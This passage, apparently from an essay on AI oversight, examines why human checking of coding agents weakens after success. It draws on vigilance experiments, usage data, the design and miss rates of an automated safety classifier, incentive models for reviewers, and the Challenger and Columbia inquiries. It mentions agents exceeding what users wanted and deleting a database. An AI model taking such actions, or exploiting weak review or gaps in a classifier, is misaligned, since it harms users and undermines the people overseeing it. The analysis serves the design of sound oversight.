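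Rarity and inattention are hard to separate as causes of missed targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, gave 60 people 1,420 searches each for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the searches for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. In the majority of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare, which surprised the researchers.

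If that result holds up, rare errors are hard to catch partly because people's minds wander during long, uneventful stretches of work, which a reliable agent produces. The result is compatible with the findings of Caruso and colleagues, since Dewis and colleagues gave participants no feedback, and the shift in how much evidence people demand tends to be weaker without feedback. But the result depends on people's own reports of mind-wandering during a very simple task, so it may not apply to reading code.

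### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Unlike participants in these experiments, users of coding agents can choose how to supervise them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how this choice varies with experience of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

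Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and approving every action is only one way to do that.

The reasons people gave for interrupting offer some evidence of vigilance. In 32% of interruptions, the largest category, the user supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. But in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, in 7% the user already had enough help, and in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step themselves. A rise in interruptions may therefore reflect impatience as well as vigilance. The study did not break these reasons down by user experience, so it doesn't show which kind of interruption grew.

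Other explanations are possible. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may have come from people discovering a setting they would have preferred all along. Anthropic acknowledges this, and adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. There may also be a selection effect, because people who distrusted the agent may have given up long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group.

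An interruption also comes later than an approval. Someone who dislikes an edit to a file can stop the agent and undo the edit, but it may be too late to stop an agent that has just deleted a customer database. Such cases seem to be uncommon. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface, the service other companies build on, were irreversible.

The study is evidence against the idea that experienced users stop supervising, but it doesn't show that they supervise well, because it didn't measure what share of the system's mistakes they caught. More than 90% of experienced users' turns ran without interruption, and the logs don't record whether the user was watching closely or had left the room. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background.

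Some of the reduction in supervision may be justified. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that people who knew more about their task gave the agent more freedom. An instruction from a novice typically set off about five actions by the agent, compared with about 12 for an expert. Novices' sessions ended in a success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, while the rate for users with intermediate knowledge or better was between 28% and 33%.

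So a user who gives an agent more freedom may be skilled rather than complacent. But an AI model rated users' expertise partly by what they asked the agent to verify, so people who checked well were more likely to count as experts. The success measure would miss any fault that the tests missed. Knowing a subject well is also different from having used an agent 750 times.

### Paid testers and a dangerous command

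Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment that measured how often people caught a dangerous command. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

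Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The company's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other allowed, which is enough to reconstruct the full results:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

In this study, using a human reviewer and the automated check together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the automated check alone. More careful reviewers might have raised the catch rate much more.

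Human performance also declined during the session. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed flat. The decline resembles complacency, since every earlier request had been harmless, but fatigue or the rarity of dangerous commands could also explain it. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points. If testers who clicked through quickly also reached more prompts, they would have lowered the later figure even if no one's attention changed.

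The decline during a session does not explain most of the failure, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Some may have brought a habit of approving from their normal work, and others may not have recognized the danger. Many probably cared less than usual because the code was not theirs and nothing they owned was at risk. The study is good evidence that a permission prompt can be a very weak check, but it provides little evidence of how reviewers change after a system has worked well for months.

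Records of real use provide weaker evidence of the same pattern. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests and suggests that many do so by reflex, although most of the requests are probably harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, so they evidently don't approve everything without thought. However, they may find it easier to have an opinion about a plan than about a single command.

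The company also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The agent did something seriously harmful that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. An AI model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have done different kinds of work.

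### An automated check becomes the default

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making the automated check, called auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. People who had already chosen another setting could keep it, and large business customers had to opt in at first. In October, the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

This mainly substitutes one check for another, because risky actions are still checked before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an AI classifier that sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those cannot lead it to a bad decision. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reasons about those. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three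 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

The classifier does not cover everything that manual approval did. Claude Code used to ask before it modified files, but in auto mode it can edit files inside the project without consulting the classifier. The company reasons that people can inspect and undo those edits later, so it relies on users to review them afterward instead of approving them beforehand.

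Auto mode can increase or reduce scrutiny, depending on what the user did before. A quarter of interactive sessions had been starting with permission checks switched off entirely, and for those users auto mode adds a check. For someone who used to read every command, Anthropic concedes that the change is "arguably a regression." In tests on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, auto mode's classifier let 17% through. In those misses, it usually detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to.

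Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, attacked it with synthetic examples, and the improvements cut its miss rate on these from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems customers depend on.

Anthropic measured the old check, human approval of the agent's actions, found it weak, and compared it with a replacement. That is a much better reason to stop requiring approval than months of good behavior by the agent, which Anthropic did not use as an argument. But Anthropic designed the comparison and built the check that won. It also has a commercial interest in the result, since it advertises that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. A replication by outsiders, with engineers working on their own code, would be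 stronger evidence.

### How long a failure keeps people alert

Dissanayake and colleagues heard in interviews that a visible mistake can make people start checking again. To test this, they had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a fault that made the supplied tests fail, and in the remaining two it had a fault that the tests did not detect. The instructions warned that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

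Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults, or 39%. They fixed 12 of 24 when the hidden fault came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they completed one correct task in between. A single success may be enough to make people relax again, though the researchers call this finding suggestive. Only six people contributed to the 1 of 11 figure, and some tasks were much harder than others. Across the whole experiment, participants who had already seen a visible failure were no better at fixing hidden faults than those who had not.

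The experiment gives stronger evidence about why people missed the faults. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did some checking beyond the required tests, but in 23 this was too general to help, such as running the supplied example again. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Only someone who read the code closely or tried an example with a refund would have noticed. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

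Participants' confidence was almost no guide to whether they had fixed the fault. Of the 43 confidence ratings for failed attempts, 34 were four or five out of five. A manager who asks reviewers whether they are still checking properly may therefore get a sincere but wrong answer.

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. The share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice may explain part of the improvement. One participant also said the results had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions", a warning that reviewers in ordinary work would not usually have.

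Participants who rated themselves more skilled in Python, the language used in the study, fixed more of the hidden faults. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39%, and advanced programmers 57%. Participants who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than those who seldom did. The groups were small, with only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Still, the result is a reason for caution about Anthropic's experienced users, because hundreds of sessions may teach people when to interrupt an agent without making them better at finding a fault it has hidden.

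### Skills that fade with disuse

Overseers can also lose skill when a reliable system leaves them little practice, as in the example of the contract lawyer. Bainbridge described the same loss among plant operators and explained that people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. The operator must also take over when something has already gone wrong and the situation calls for more skill than usual.

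A company may not notice this loss for years. Bainbridge observed that the automated plants of the time relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have. Software companies may be in a similar position, because their reviewers learned by writing code themselves. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed had already noticed a decline: "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI."

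Mitchell and colleagues review research on this problem and conclude that using AI agents erodes the abilities people need to oversee them. Beginners may be most at risk, because they may never acquire those skills. Experienced people develop shortcuts. For example, some developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. But the evidence is uneven. Some of it concerns how much people rely on AI during a task, which could change as soon as they decide to be more careful. Early results also link writing essays with AI to weaker connections between brain regions, but this is even less direct evidence that people become worse reviewers.

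The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from medicine. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centers, before and after the centers introduced AI to help find growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before the introduction and 22.4% in the three months after.

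The doctors were experienced, which makes the drop more worrying, but there are serious objections to calling it a loss of skill. Patients were not randomly assigned, so those examined without AI in the second period may have been less likely to have adenomas. The centers also performed many more colonoscopies in that period, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have become used to the system pointing out growths and looked less actively when it was off, a habit that would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

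## Why organizations pay for less checking after success

Even if reviewers never grew tired or complacent, a company could sensibly pay for fewer reviews as its AI system improved. A review is worth paying for when it costs less than the average loss it prevents, which is the error rate times the share of errors that reviewers catch times the cost of an escaped error.

### When a review is worth its price

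In the running example, a review costs $20. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of bad changes, and each one they miss costs the company $10,000. Review breaks even when $20 ÷ (0.60 × $10,000) = 0.33% of changes are bad, or one in 300. If 1% of the agent's changes are bad, the average review prevents $60 of losses, and the company gains a net $400,000 a month by reviewing all 10,000 changes. If the agent improves until only 0.1% are bad, the average review prevents $6 of losses, and reviewing them all loses the company $140,000 a month.

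A company needs to know both the error rate and the catch rate to use this calculation. Suppose 1% of changes are still bad but tired reviewers now catch only 15% of them. The average review then prevents $15 of losses, which is less than the review costs, so cancelling reviews saves $50,000 a month overall. But restoring the catch rate to 60% would prevent a further $450,000 of losses each month, so repairing the review is much better unless the repair is very expensive.

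The calculation also treats all changes as equally risky. Suppose the error rate is 0.1%, but eight of the ten bad changes each month are among the 1,000 riskiest. Reviewing only those 1,000 would cost $20,000 and prevent $48,000 of losses, while reviewing the other 9,000 would cost $180,000 and prevent $12,000. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found a similar result in an online fact-checking experiment. The best policy let the AI decide alone when it was confident and sent uncertain cases to people, along with the AI's prediction. Such a policy works only if the AI's confidence reliably predicts whether it is right.

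### How a rare disaster changes the answer

Now suppose that one change in a million causes a disaster costing $50 million, such as the loss of every customer's data. That adds $50 to the expected loss from each change. If reviewers catch 60% of these changes too, each review is worth another $30:

| Share of changes with ordinary errors | Value of a review, ordinary errors only | Value including the rare disaster | Cost of a review |
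|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $60 | $90 | $20 |
| 0.33% | $20 | $50 | $20 |
| 0.1% | $6 | $36 | $20 |

At an error rate of 0.1%, the company should now review every change instead of none, but its records would probably look the same either way. At 10,000 changes a month, a one-in-a-million failure happens about once every eight years, so the company can learn almost nothing about it from several good months.

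Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer again. If the disaster happens once in three million changes, a review is worth $16, which is less than it costs. The same is true if reviewers are worse at catching very rare errors. Players in the search game described earlier found only 27% of the rarest items, and at that catch rate for disasters, a review is worth $19.50.

The company may also be able to prevent the disaster more cheaply by blocking the agent's access to the customer database. That would remove most of the $30 and make cutting reviews easier to justify. An organization that wants to check less after a good run should therefore use the system's access and safeguards to estimate the worst it could do, since the track record will seldom contain an example.

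### Why paying for good results stops working

So far, we have treated the catch rate as fixed, but reviewers choose how carefully to read, and their employer usually can't observe that choice. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, argue that motivating careful review becomes more expensive as AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose that reading a change carefully costs a reviewer $3 more in effort than approving it unread. The company can't see this effort, so it pays a bonus for every change that turns out to be correct. A reviewer who reads nothing still earns the bonus whenever the agent was right, so careful reading earns extra money only when the agent was wrong and the reviewer catches the error. If p is the agent's error rate and careful reviewers catch 60% of errors, this happens with probability 0.6p, so the bonus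 must be at least $3 ÷ (0.6p), or $5 ÷ p, to make careful reading worthwhile.

When 5% of changes are bad, a bonus of $100 is enough. The bonus must rise to $500 at 1% and $5,000 at 0.1%. The company pays it on nearly every change, because nearly every change is correct. At an error rate of 0.1%, the company would spend about $50 million a month to catch some of the ten bad changes, which would cost $100,000 in total if none were caught.

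Rational leaders may choose not to pay for the effort of human review, even when people and AI working together would give the best results, according to a partly AI-written summary from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative. They may instead delay adopting the better AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Companies that keep requiring human review without paying for the effort may "quietly lose it."

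Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general result. If the bonus rises in proportion to the number of correct results and the worker values every dollar equally, the required payment grows at least in proportion to 1/p. Random spot checks don't help, because they usually land on tasks that the AI got right, which a careless worker also passes. Paying people for agreeing with other reviewers has the same weakness. They also prove that under any rule where better results never reduce pay, including bonuses for reaching a target, the required payment still grows without limit as p approaches zero, although the minimum they prove for this case grows only with the logarithm of 1/p.

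A well-chosen bonus rule can postpone the problem. Suppose each reviewer handles 1,000 changes a month and earns a bonus only if no bad change escapes. At an error rate of 0.1%, careful reading raises the chance of a faultless month from 37% to 67%. A bonus of about $9,900 would repay the $3,000 of effort that careful reading takes each month, at an average cost of less than $7 a change. But if the error rate falls to 0.01%, careful reading raises the chance only from 90% to 96%, and the bonus must be about $54,000, at an average cost of $52 a change. The company would also have to discover every escaped error to know which months were faultless.

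The model assumes that pay cannot be negative. At an error rate of 0.1%, a fine of $5,000 for each escaped error would create the same incentive as the $5,000 bonus and cost the company far less, but few reviewers would accept such a contract. The model also leaves out people who read carefully because they take pride in their work. The model is therefore better evidence that ordinary performance pay will stop motivating reviewers than that all reviewers will stop trying.

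### Paying people to catch planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose paying workers to correct planted errors, which don't become rarer as the AI improves. The employer makes the AI's answer wrong in a small, random share of tasks, called sentinel tasks, and pays a bonus each time a worker corrects one.

Suppose the company in the running example plants an error in one of every 50 changes. A reviewer who reads carefully then has a 0.02 × 0.60 = 1.2% chance of earning the bonus on any change. With a $250 bonus, that chance is worth $3, which is enough to justify the effort. The company plants 200 errors a month, reviewers catch 120, and the bonuses cost $30,000. This cost stays the same whether the agent's own error rate is 5% or 0.001%.

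In the general version, Yin and colleagues show that a worker chooses the effort e at which

ρ × μ(b) × q′(e) = c′(e).

Here ρ is the share of tasks with a planted error, μ(b) is the value of the bonus b to the worker, q′(e) is the increase in the catch rate from slightly more effort, and c′(e) is the burden of that extra effort on the worker. The AI's error rate doesn't appear in the equation, so a more accurate AI no longer weakens the worker's incentive to check.

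The employer can make the planted errors by altering correct answers or by reusing real AI mistakes that people have corrected. Real mistakes are harder to recognize as plants. If workers can identify the planted errors without checking the work, they can collect the bonuses while ignoring everything else.

Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on data from a political survey and a protein study, where it cut the budget needed for equally precise estimates by about 80% and 70%, respectively. But the workers were mathematical models that responded to pay exactly as the theory assumes, so the savings are weak evidence of how real reviewers would behave.

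Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested a related idea on 180 people. They started from the premise that a rational person will sometimes accept an AI's answer even when their own would be more accurate. If working alone takes effort worth $3, and the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one total $30, accepting the AI's answer makes sense unless the person's own answer is at least ten percentage points more likely to be right than the AI's.

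The participants classified 30 distorted images with AI advice. One group earned six pence for each correct answer. A second group earned three pence, plus three more if they answered correctly without accepting the AI's advice. A third group also earned three pence, but their bonus for independent correct answers was six pence and applied only to images where the AI was not confident. The third group's bonus reduced overreliance and improved the results, while people in the second group pursued their bonus at the expense of accuracy. The researchers had chosen the images so that people outperformed the AI on a third of them. The experiment supports rewarding human effort where it is useful, but it doesn't show whether rewards can keep people alert for an error that appears once in a thousand changes.

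Incentives also depend on how good reviewers believe the AI is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who divide limited effort among projects they complete with an AI. When the workers judge the AI accurately, a better AI improves their joint performance because they spend less effort on each project and complete more of them. Workers who overrate the AI reduce their effort too much, and over some range a better AI leads to worse results. Underrating the AI only slows the improvement. If the model is right, a company with a reliable agent should worry more about reviewers who overrate it than about reviewers who are too suspicious.

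### Why a supervisor may never learn which is better

In a mathematical model by de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, experience sometimes never corrects these mistaken beliefs. A doctor supervises a machine that recommends for or against biopsies. The doctor doesn't know whether the machine's judgment is better or worse than their own, and updates their view each time they learn whether a recommendation was right. But they learn this only if they perform the biopsy.

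Suppose a machine is one of two kinds, and its users don't know which. The better kind detects 90% of cancers and raises a false alarm for 10% of healthy patients. The worse kind detects 80% and raises a false alarm for 20%. A correct alarm is then slight evidence that the machine is the better kind, while a false alarm is stronger evidence that it is the worse kind.

If cancer is rare, the doctor may never settle on trusting the better machine. With 10 cancers among 1,000 patients, a doctor who follows its advice sees 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones. The false alarms reduce the doctor's trust. The machine also correctly spares 891 healthy patients a biopsy, but this doesn't restore trust because nobody verifies those cases. Eventually the doctor returns to their own judgment and performs some biopsies that the machine advised against. The results show that the machine was usually right,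 so trust recovers and the cycle starts again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle can continue forever.

If cancer is common, the doctor may come to trust the worse machine. With 700 cancers among 1,000 patients, that machine raises 560 correct alarms and 60 false ones. It also misses 140 cancers, but a doctor who follows its advice never biopsies those patients and so doesn't discover the misses. The results the doctor does see look good, and the doctor can become permanently convinced that the machine is the better one.

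A company that uses an automated reviewer can be in a similar position. If engineers examine only the changes that the reviewer flags, they see its correct and false alarms but not the bad changes it missed. The problem is less severe than in the model, because some missed faults later cause incidents that reveal them. The doctor in the model also ignores how often the machine raises an alarm, which is a clue to which kind of machine it is.

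The model also implies a remedy. If the doctor decides every case on their own judgment and only afterward compares the machine's recommendation with the result, they eventually learn which is better. A company can therefore learn more from a trial in which engineers review changes independently of the automated reviewer than from a year of approving or overruling its decisions. The trial costs more, and it is easiest to arrange before the company gets used to relying on the machine.

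### What organizations learn from success

Organizations may also learn less from success than from failure. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) studied rocket launches by companies and government space programs. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the study covered more than 4,600 launches from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. Organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not. Madsen and Desai estimated that after a year, organizations still had 89% of the knowledge they gained from a failure, but only 34% of the knowledge from a success. If knowledge kept fading at those rates, 79% and 12% would remain after two years.

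These figures suggest that a long run of success leaves an organization with little fresh knowledge of what can go wrong. But the researchers only inferred that knowledge from how well past successes and failures predicted the outcome of the next launch, and this kind of analysis has a serious statistical problem.

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) explains a problem with studies of this type, which commonly try to predict failure from an organization's running totals of past successes and failures. Between one failure and the next, the total of failures stays the same while the total of successes rises, and the stretch always ends with a failure. A regression therefore tends to find that additional successes make failure more likely, even if failures occur purely at random.

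Bennett and Snyder simulated series of 1,000 attempts in which every attempt had the same 1% chance of failure. There was no learning to find, but the standard method usually found statistically significant learning from failure. A better method, applied to more than 111,000 liver transplants in the United States, found no direct evidence of such learning. After a patient died within a day of a transplant, the next patient at the same center was about 0.7 percentage points more likely to die that soon. The usual risk was just over 1%. The estimate is imprecise, and the true increase could be close to zero.

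The criticism makes the precise figures of 89% and 34% hard to rely on, but it doesn't prove Madsen and Desai wrong, because their analysis differed in some ways from the simulated version. There is also reason to expect AI users to learn differently than launch organizations do. A failed launch is obvious and prompts an investigation, while an AI agent's error may go unnoticed for months. Lessons about one version of an agent may also be out of date when the next one arrives.

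### Near misses that count as successes

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in failure but by luck did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that managers find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures. In one experiment, they gave two groups the same information about past failures but told only one about a near miss. They found that people tend to count near misses as successes and then make riskier decisions.

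Later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin indicates that people's response to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. Those who saw it as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later dangers and took more risk, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015). Taking more risk is a mistake only if luck prevented the disaster. If a safeguard prevented it, the near miss is some evidence that the safeguard works.

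Suppose the agent in the running example deletes a customer database, and engineers restore it from a backup. If the company makes and tests backups every hour, the recovery shows that a planned defense worked. If an engineer happened to make a copy that morning for another purpose, the company was lucky. Both events would look the same in a record of only customer harm, and both would help the agent qualify for less checking.

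Meta's rule for its RACER agent could have this weakness, since it relies on production incidents, reverts and rejections. If nobody noticed a dangerous change, and it did no damage because customers weren't yet using the feature, it would count as a success. Organizations that reduce scrutiny based on a track record should therefore record near misses separately and ask what prevented the harm in each case.

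### Drift under cost pressure

Checks can weaken even if nobody in the organization draws a conclusion from its success. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described an organization as free to work in many ways within three limits. It goes out of business if its work costs too much, its staff cannot cope if the workload is too heavy, and it has an accident if it takes too many risks. Managers try to cut costs, and staff try to save effort. Both pressures move the organization toward the safety limit, which people notice less because they rarely reach it.

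Multiple layers of protection can hide this movement. When one layer weakens, the others still prevent accidents, so nobody sees an immediate effect. Rasmussen concluded that under strong cost pressure, such defenses are "likely to degenerate systematically through time." An ordinary variation in someone's behavior may then trigger an accident, and preventing that action would probably only have delayed the accident.

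For example, suppose the company in the running example protects its code with automated tests, an AI reviewer and a human reviewer. Each catches 60% of the bad changes that reach it, so 6.4% of all bad changes escape. The team that runs the tests removes some slow ones, so the tests now catch only 40%. Escapes rise to 9.6%, which is hard to notice when there are few bad changes. The other two teams then make similar cuts, each assuming that the remaining checks are as good as before. Once all three catch only 40%, 21.6% of bad changes escape, more than three times the original share. The true figures would probably be worse, because an error that gets past one check is more likely to get past the others.

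Success contributes to this drift because it hides the effect of each cut. Rasmussen's example was the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for the ship's equipment, loading, passenger numbers and schedules had each tried to cut costs in their own area, and none could easily see how their decisions combined.

Rasmussen's account draws on accident reports and decades of industrial research, but it does not measure how fast organizations drift or how many stop in time. Accident reports also leave out organizations that cut costs without having an accident. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift, but this shows only that the idea is consistent, not that such drift is common.

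The theory also casts doubt on some common remedies. Rasmussen expected that people would adapt to any extra safety margin and use it up, and that safety campaigns would work only while someone kept up the pressure. Rasmussen thought the most promising approach was to show people where the limit of safe operation lies and let them practice working near it. For the teams in the example, that would mean measuring the combined catch rate of all three checks before any team reduces its own.

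### People who lose trust after seeing mistakes

Success doesn't always lead people to trust an automated system. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with a total of 2,367 participants. In the first, people predicted how well business students would do, and could earn up to $10 for accurate forecasts. Before choosing between their own forecasts and a statistical model's, some participants saw how the model performed on 15 students. Those who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than a person. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

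Such a reaction can make an organization check too much. Suppose one of the agent's ten bad changes each month causes an embarrassing outage, and the company goes back to reviewing everything. If it faces no risk of a rare disaster, it will spend $200,000 a month to prevent $60,000 of losses. The agent's error rate is the same as before, so the outage may be the only thing that has changed.

These studies measured how people act after seeing an algorithm make mistakes. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that others have cited them as if they showed how often people use algorithms in general. The paper's subtitle is "People prefer algorithmic to human judgment." A reviewer might therefore trust a coding agent at first, trust it more as its changes cause no trouble, and suddenly lose that trust when an error becomes obvious.

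The participants in the first study learned the correct answer after every practice forecast, so they could not overlook the model's mistakes. Few reviewers of an agent's work get such feedback. A company that checks less will find fewer of the agent's mistakes and have less reason to become suspicious. Distrust after visible errors therefore does not reliably keep scrutiny from declining, especially where checks have already declined.

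Distrust is also different from careful checking. Dietvorst and colleagues let people either use the model or abandon it, and many chose a less accurate human instead. Participants could not keep the model and check its work more closely, which would often be the best response to an agent's mistake.

An AI can lead people to make less effort even when they distrust it. In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. They still made less effort when the AI was confident.

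## What past incidents show about success and weaker checks

Experiments and economic models can explain how success could weaken an organization's checks, but not whether this has led to serious harm. Accident investigations are more useful for that, because investigators can read old memos and staffing records and ask managers why they made a cut.

Almost every organization that has an accident had some success beforehand, so it is easy to blame success too quickly. Three questions help to avoid this:

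- Did scrutiny fall before the incident?
- Was past success the stated or documented reason?
- Would the old level of checking probably have caught the failure?

An incident is strong evidence that success caused harm by weakening checks only if the answer to all three questions is yes. None of the main cases clearly meets that standard.

| Incident | Did scrutiny fall beforehand? | Was success a documented reason? | Would the old checks have caught it? |
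|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, 1986 | Yes | Yes, for some of the cuts | Possibly |
| Columbia, 2003 | Yes | Yes, together with cost | Doubtful |
| Uber test car, 2018 | Yes | No | Probably |
| Patriot missiles, 2003 | No record of a fall | Yes, as one influence on operators | Unknown |
| Amazon outages, 2025–2026 | Unknown | No | Unknown |

### Challenger and the "operational" Shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA had weakened its safety organization in the years before the launch.

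NASA declared the Shuttle operational in late 1982, after only four test flights. The Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, then lost safety and quality staff while the number of flights rose. In March 1983, NASA stopped requiring Marshall to report flight safety problems and trends to the Shuttle program's managers in Houston. Technicians also stopped inspecting the O-rings at the launch site.

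The link between success and the change in reporting is well documented. The safety director who proposed the change later explained that the old requirements were not productive in the program's operational phase. The Shuttle had flown five times when the change was made, a very short record for such a complicated machine. The Commission had to infer the reason for the staff cuts, and thought that managers had expected "routine" flights to need less safety work. Success can't explain every loss of scrutiny, because a panel that looked for dangers to Shuttle crews effectively stopped working in 1980, the year before the first flight.

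It is harder to say whether the old checks would have prevented the Challenger accident. Engineers found damage to the O-rings in the field joints, the type that failed on Challenger, on one of the first nine flights and on more than half of the flights after that. Nobody analyzed this trend, although Marshall's quality director said afterward that the data "just jumps off the page at you." The Commission concluded that a properly functioning safety program might have avoided the accident.

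But many people already knew about the damage. Engineers at Marshall and at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had given it considerable attention, and the NASA official in charge of space flight heard about it in 1985. Colleagues assured the official that testing the joints at a higher pressure would reduce the damage, but the higher pressure had probably made it worse. Marshall also ignored one of the remaining reporting rules. It had placed a formal constraint on the next six launches because of O-ring damage and never told the managers in Houston, so it might well have ignored the old rules too.

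### How engineers came to accept the damage

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the original records and concluded, contrary to the official report, that the accident resulted from mistake, not misconduct. According to Columbia Magazine, she found that NASA had a clear process for making these decisions and consistently followed it. Engineers couldn't observe the O-rings during a flight, so they predicted how the rings would behave and learned what had happened only when the hardware came back.

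Vaughan called the resulting pattern the normalization of deviance, and it could develop without anyone skipping a review or breaking a rule. When engineers found damage they had not predicted, they analyzed it and judged the risk acceptable, which set a precedent. Similar damage was then within their experience, and slightly worse damage seemed like a small step.

This makes the problem harder to detect than missing reviews. In the running example, suppose the coding agent submits a change that fails one test. A reviewer investigates, finds the failure harmless, and writes a justification. Six months later, reviewers routinely approve changes that fail five tests, each time citing earlier approvals. Every change is still reviewed and every decision has a written reason, but the standard for approval has fallen.

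*Challenger* (Starbuck and Milliken, 1988) describes a related process called fine-tuning. Repeated success makes people more confident of succeeding again. Engineers and managers, whose goals partly conflict, keep adjusting the system as they learn from experience. The adjustments lower the chance of success, and the process continues until something serious goes wrong. The changes to the boosters fit this description. Besides ending the O-ring inspections, NASA changed the putty in the joints and reused more of the rocket casings.

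### Columbia and the "mature" Shuttle

NASA repeated much of this history after it resumed flying. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck the wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) lists "reliance on past success as a substitute for sound engineering practices" among the causes.

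In 1995, an advisory committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early space flight, called the Shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended considerably less NASA oversight. NASA accepted the advice. According to the Board's staffing figures, the number of civil servants working on the Shuttle at NASA's three main human spaceflight centers fell 53%, from 3,577 in 1993 to 1,690 in 2002. NASA also cut mandatory inspection points by more than half.

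This was partly substitution, because a private contractor, United Space Alliance, took over many of the inspections. But its checks were less independent. Its contract let it keep 35% of any savings it made, although it had to meet safety conditions to earn performance fees. Previously, a government engineering team and a contractor team at NASA's launch site had checked each other's work. A senior engineer there wrote to President Clinton in 1995 that removing this system was the biggest threat to crews since Challenger.

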